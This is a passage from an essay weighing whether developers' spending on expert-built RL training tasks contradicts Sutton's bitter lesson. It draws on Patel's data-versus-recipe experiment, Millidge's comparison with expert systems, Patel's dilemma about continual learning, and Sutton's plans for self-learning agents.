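The harness also has a large effect on the score. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that keeps its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% on the other. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model keeps notes. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes some of the trouble its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had to discarded reasoning and truncated history. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which legal advice often lacks.

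### Crossing model recipes with text collections

Another approach to the dispute is to ask how much past progress came from data. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, published an experiment on this in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one public model recipe (a network design with its training settings) and one public collection of text. They trained small models using different pairings of recipe and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text.

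Models trained on different text can't fairly be compared by how well they predict it, so the team used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They expressed each improvement as a compute multiplier,

$$M=\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}},$$

where $C_{\text{old}}$ is the computation the older version needs to reach a given score and $C_{\text{new}}$ is what the newer one needs. At a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, six years of better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. With the 2025 text, a model could match the older result using about $8\times10^{17}$ operations.

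The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44 times, but the team measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

The models were tiny. By the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, $10^{19}$ operations are enough to train a model with about 300 million weights on 6 billion tokens. Larger models may be less sensitive to poor text, and many recipe improvements matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. The tests were also narrow. Models trained on the Pile, which includes medical papers and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the 2019 web text, probably because the tests didn't measure that knowledge.

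*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, gives a rougher estimate that points the same way. Matching GPT-2 now costs about one six-hundredth of what it did in 2019, and the essay's guess is that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5. It treats paid expert data as a separate source of progress but gives no figure for it.

Patel's experiment left out expert-made and synthetic data, so we can infer little about bankers' rubrics from the 12.0. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, engineers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model, then ran it over a vast number of them. Although building the program took human work, engineers can run it on more pages with little extra labor. Each new merger model, by contrast, takes more of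 a banker's time. But filtering can't create text that nobody has written, which is one reason to commission experts.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would train the same frontier model with and without purchased expert data. A developer could start three copies from one base model and give each the same amount of computing:

1. The first trains on everything, including the purchased tasks.
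2. The second trains without them and spends the computing on the remaining tasks.
3. The third replaces them with tasks that models generated.

People with no stake in the result would then write tests for professions the purchased tasks covered and for professions they didn't. If the first copy scored higher only in the covered professions, that would support the hand-engineering reading. If it scored higher in both, expert data would look like a general input. If the third copy did as well as the first, developers could stop buying much of the expert data.

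The full comparison would be expensive. DeepSeek put its RL budget for V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, so two extra runs on that scale would add more than 20% of that cost. Using smaller models would be cheaper, but transfer may depend on model size. Developers presumably run partial versions in private when they decide what to buy, but none seems to have published the full comparison.

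## Does paying for expert work contradict the bitter lesson?

Nobody has published that experiment, so people argue about what the purchases show. They often confuse three questions: whether developers need paid human work now, whether they will need more of it as models improve, and whether paying for it contradicts Sutton's thesis. The answers can differ. Someone might think developers need bankers today and still expect each new generation of models to need fewer of them.

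### Do developers need human work now?

Mechanize, the company that builds training environments, argues that they do. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, compare two well-known systems:

1. DeepMind used more computation to train AlphaGo Zero than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.
2. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program.
3. The main difference was that AlphaGo Zero learned from Go games and GPT-3 from human language.
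4. So developers can't make up for narrow training material by adding computation.

This is a good argument against the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which holds that computation alone is enough, but a weaker argument for hiring experts. GPT-3 learned from text that people had written for their own reasons, so the comparison mostly shows the value of broad training data. The two systems also differed in design, since a network built for a Go board couldn't have processed an essay.

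Besiroglu and colleagues also claim that good environments are now the bottleneck, and that progress will depend on full-time specialists instead of contractors. The results of 2026 don't support the claim about contractors. Mercor relies on contractors, and its revenue doubled in six months. GLM 4.7 also improved a lot on legal work after training on Mercor's tasks.

Other people thought that RL had so far used poor environments, and that models would suddenly improve much faster once developers bought better ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He argued that developers had already been improving their environments in late 2024 and 2025, so the progress people had seen included the effects of this work. Each advance looks enormous to those working on it, but steady progress takes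 a constant supply of them. He counted perhaps two in about 20 years that clearly broke the trend: large-scale deep learning, starting with the 2012 ImageNet network, and generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1.

If Greenblatt is right, developers need better environments, much as they need more chips, just to keep up the usual pace. This fits the view that expert data is one more input that money buys. It also means that a developer who stopped paying for environments would probably fall behind, unless they had something equally good to spend the money on.

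Overall progress can look steady while some fields speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of its four measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, where programs can easily check answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent RL hasn't focused on that kind of work. We would expect this pattern under the hand-engineering reading, but Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

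Greenblatt has since become more impressed by progress in such fields. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. He also expected much better results on large software tasks that are easy to check. This doesn't show he was wrong about environments, which are only one possible cause of the progress. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy suggests another, that models do well on these projects partly because the work is easy to split up and delegate.

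It's also unclear how long the faster pace can last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on how quickly AI models are becoming able to do longer tasks, points out that if RL is driving the gains, the pace depends on how long developers can keep scaling RL. The essay's guess is not much more than another year.

### Must the work grow as models improve?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks developers are repeating the expert systems era with more money. In the 1980s, many companies built expert systems, programs that made decisions using rules engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. For the tenant's lease, a rule might have been "If the lease has a break clause and the notice period has not passed, recommend giving notice." A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to the facts of a case.

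Some of these systems were useful. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to work out which parts a customer's order needed. But specialists often couldn't explain how they made their decisions, and the systems failed on cases no rule covered. New rules could conflict with old ones, so the systems became harder to maintain as they grew.

Millidge's argument is roughly:

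1. Expert systems depended on people writing down expertise one field at a time.
2. Developers again pay experts to record their expertise one field at a time, now as worked examples and practice tasks.
3. Covering every human skill this way would be extremely expensive and slow.
4. A truly general AI wouldn't need such thorough preparation, so today's models probably lack an essential ability to learn.

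This made Millidge expect general AI slightly later than he had before.

The comparison with expert systems fits demonstrations better than RL, because a model trained on demonstrations learns to copy what the expert did. An expert system follows its lease rule exactly and can't use it for anything else, whereas a model trained with a rubric has to work out how to reach a good answer, and what it learns can help with other tasks. For example, GLM 4.6 got better at using unrelated software after practicing customer support for a computer-parts shop. Training on new tasks also doesn't have to make a model worse at old ones. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in a second environment, its score in the first hardly changed.

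Training on human examples may share another weakness of expert systems. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* compares writing hundreds of rules with collecting hundreds of examples for each pattern. Both cover common cases well but miss many rare ones, and developers don't know which. The essay concludes that AI will always depend on human contributions where it has to learn human knowledge, because the world keeps changing.

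That may be true, but a permanent need doesn't have to grow. If tax law changes every year, a developer will need tax advisers every year to update its tasks, but the amount of work could stay the same even as the model improves.

A common reply to Millidge is that developers only need a general procedure for adding skills. They find valuable work that models do badly, build tasks for it, add the tasks to the next large training run and repeat. People learn much more efficiently than this, but a company that kept following the procedure might still automate most jobs within a decade or so. Models can also take over parts of the procedure. After training on enough different skills, models might also learn each new one from fewer tasks.

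The last point could make an enormous difference to the cost. At $1.2 million per field, 1,000 fields would cost $1.2 billion. Now suppose that each field needs 1% fewer tasks than the one before. The total is then

$$\$1.2\text{ million}\times\sum_{k=0}^{999}0.99^k\approx\$120\text{ million},$$

and it would stay at about $120 million no matter how many more fields the developer added. If each field instead needed 0.1% more tasks than the one before, 1,000 fields would cost about $2.1 billion, and the total would keep rising.

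Nobody seems to have measured this rate for a leading model. Transfer reduces the number of tasks needed, but as models improve, experts have to write harder tasks that each take longer. Spending on expert work is clearly growing, but developers are also adding more skills, so we can't infer from total spending whether each new skill is getting cheaper.

Developers could also limit the growth by having models build the environments. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, without a sudden takeoff. He wrote that engineers might need a few days to make a good new type of environment. To do it mostly alone, he guessed, a model would have to complete tasks of about 24 hours at least 80% of the time, which might take three years. DeepSeek's partly automated pipeline of September 2026 fits that expectation.

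Millidge also argued that better data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress, and that claim has held up well so far. His example was that Qwen 3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He suggested testing this by combining old and new training recipes with old and new data, and expected the data to matter more. Dwarkesh Patel ran almost exactly this experiment in 2026 and found that better text helped more than better recipes, though he didn't include paid expert data.

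### Patel's dilemma

Patel also made one of the best-known arguments against reading the spending as a sign of fast progress. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, cites Millidge's description of the billions paid to experts and argues:

1. Models will either soon learn on the job by themselves, as people do, or they won't.
2. If they will, there is no point in training them beforehand to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.
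3. If they won't, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close.
4. So the purchases are either pointless or a sign that such AI is still some way off.

People can start work without first practicing with every program they might use, and Patel thinks a model with a similar ability to learn could too.

The usual objection is that teaching a model a skill in advance can be worthwhile even if the model could learn it on the job. Suppose learning an accounting program takes $10 in computing and employee time at each company that uses the model. A million companies would spend $10 million. The developer could instead buy a set of tasks for $1.2 million, teach the skill once and give it to every copy, and the total would still be lower after paying for the computing. Sutton also sees a great advantage in copying. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that digital agents could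 pass on what one of them had learned, whereas every human child has to start over. But he thought this sharing between agents would matter much more than learning from people.

Patel agrees that it makes sense to prepare models for browsers and other common tools, but he objects that most jobs also depend on local knowledge. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for every such small task.

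This is a strong argument against trying to cover all work with purchased tasks. Those tasks are still useful because they can teach a model to look for local knowledge, such as a client's preference mentioned in an old email. But searching email won't help much when a worker, like the biologist, knows the answer by sight and has never written it down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the dilemma in a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei*. He said Anthropic builds environments to get broad improvement, so a task about Excel isn't there only to teach Excel, just as Anthropic doesn't try to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on roughly a billion words of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, could do tasks it hadn't been trained to do.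 For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though not very well. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from contest mathematics to code and then to many other tasks.

The transfer results for large models give Amodei some support. But the web pages for GPT-2 were practically free, while developers pay for many of their environments, so the same breadth would cost much more. Amodei is also less certain about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel, though he already sees skills carrying over to it. His company, Anthropic, is a major buyer of environments and benefits if people believe the environments work.

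Another problem with the dilemma is that learning on the job is a matter of degree. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, which collects replies to an earlier essay by Patel, Greenblatt suggests that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. RL can do something similar. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learning from each attempt, but he says they are getting better at both.

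Patel also forecast gradual progress. He expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he expected human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. If he is right, models will spend years learning a little on the job while still benefiting from preparation. Developers who buy tasks during that time aren't wasting their money, but the more modest half of Patel's conclusion still holds, because they probably don't expect a model to learn like a person next year.

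Some limited continual learning products already exist. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, a former student of Sutton's, counts two of Cursor's coding models as continual learning because their weights change with new user data. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and updates one shared model, so a user can't teach it something specific the way a manager could teach a new employee.

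Some people who expect general AI soon argue instead that the purchased tasks only have to produce an AI researcher, and that many copies of it will then work out how to learn like humans. Patel finds it very unlikely that a system without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He also points out that an AI researcher wouldn't need to practice making PowerPoint slides. This is less convincing, because developers also sell their models to consultants, which gives them a good reason to buy those tasks whatever they believe about automated research.

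### Does Sutton's thesis forbid it?

Sutton did not say whether knowledge in training data counts as built in. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* calls this gap a "giant loophole". Brooks objected in 2019 that labeled pictures also put human knowledge into a system, and Sutton now seems to agree that this happens with language models.

In September 2025 he told Patel that these models are a way of using massive computation but also of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to do better eventually, which would make language models another example of his lesson. In May 2026, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that it remained to be seen whether something would replace them. Later that year he told Sequoia Capital that they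 are both a positive and a negative example. The internet allowed them to grow enormously, but it is finite and will eventually hold them back. His view has changed little over the year, and his argument is:

1. Methods that relied on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that made better use of computation.
2. Language models rely on human knowledge, first from the internet and now also from people who choose or create training data.
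3. People can supply only a tiny part of what there is to learn about the world.
4. So systems that learn from their own experience will probably overtake language models.

This is a prediction about which method will win, and it's compatible with rubrics being useful today. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge and that in principle it doesn't have to conflict with learning. But he told Patel that although researchers could always have started with human knowledge and moved on to more scalable methods, in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He suspects that people become too attached to the human knowledge. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of research that might not hold for the next 70.

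Patel's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* argues that human data may be a temporary aid. He borrows AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out, but without which nobody could have gone from water wheels to solar panels. Similarly, AlphaGo started with human games and still became better than any human, and AlphaZero later did even better without them. Patel also argues that RL without prior training on human text couldn't have produced a model that solves olympiad problems.

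Other cases support this view. Image researchers found ways to train without labels, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations of reasoning. These researchers seem to have been willing to give up human knowledge. But nobody has found a good replacement for expert rubrics in judging legal advice, and developers who have spent billions on tasks may be slower to change course than a small research team.

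Training on purchased tasks also partly fits Sutton's ideal. He told Patel that in a scalable method, an agent tries things and sees what works. A model does this when it makes 16 attempts at a legal memo and learns from their scores. But people chose the goal and built the setting, which is why Patel calls RL environments "human furnished playgrounds". The model also stops learning when training ends, while Sutton wants agents that keep learning throughout their use.

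Sutton also objects to having models generate the tasks. He told Sequoia Capital that the turn to synthetic data is "just a big mistake", because a program that generates data can represent only a tiny part of the real world. Javed asked who would produce the data if every engineer at the AI companies went on vacation. To build a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data it needs. Javed wants the drone to learn from its own flights instead.

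The interviewer objected that many newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers build those simulators and repair them whenever real driving reveals a fault. He thinks agents should instead learn their own simulators and correct them from experience.

DeepSeek's task-building agents partly answer Javed's vacation question, though they still draw on the employees' daily work. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* gives two more reasons to doubt Sutton's objection. The objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers. Models can also get worse when synthetic data replaces human data, but other researchers didn't find this when developers added synthetic data to the human data.

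So Sutton's remark seems too sweeping for synthetic data in general. It's more convincing for his example of knowing what another person is thinking. A model can invent a thousand clients for a simulated law firm, but it can't find out from them what a particular real client wants.

Sutton's larger prediction remains untested because he doesn't yet have a system to compare with language models. He proposes a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", in which an agent sets itself problems and learns from trying to solve them. It depends on networks that can keep learning without losing old skills. According to The Tech, he told his MIT audience that researchers don't have such networks yet, and that this is the main reason he can't show large-scale examples.

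In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. Within 5 to 10 years, they hope to have a model with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Javed says this would be impossible with current hardware. If the model works and outperforms models trained on experts' tasks, Sutton will have been right about the long-run result of training on those tasks, even if they were a good investment in the meantime.
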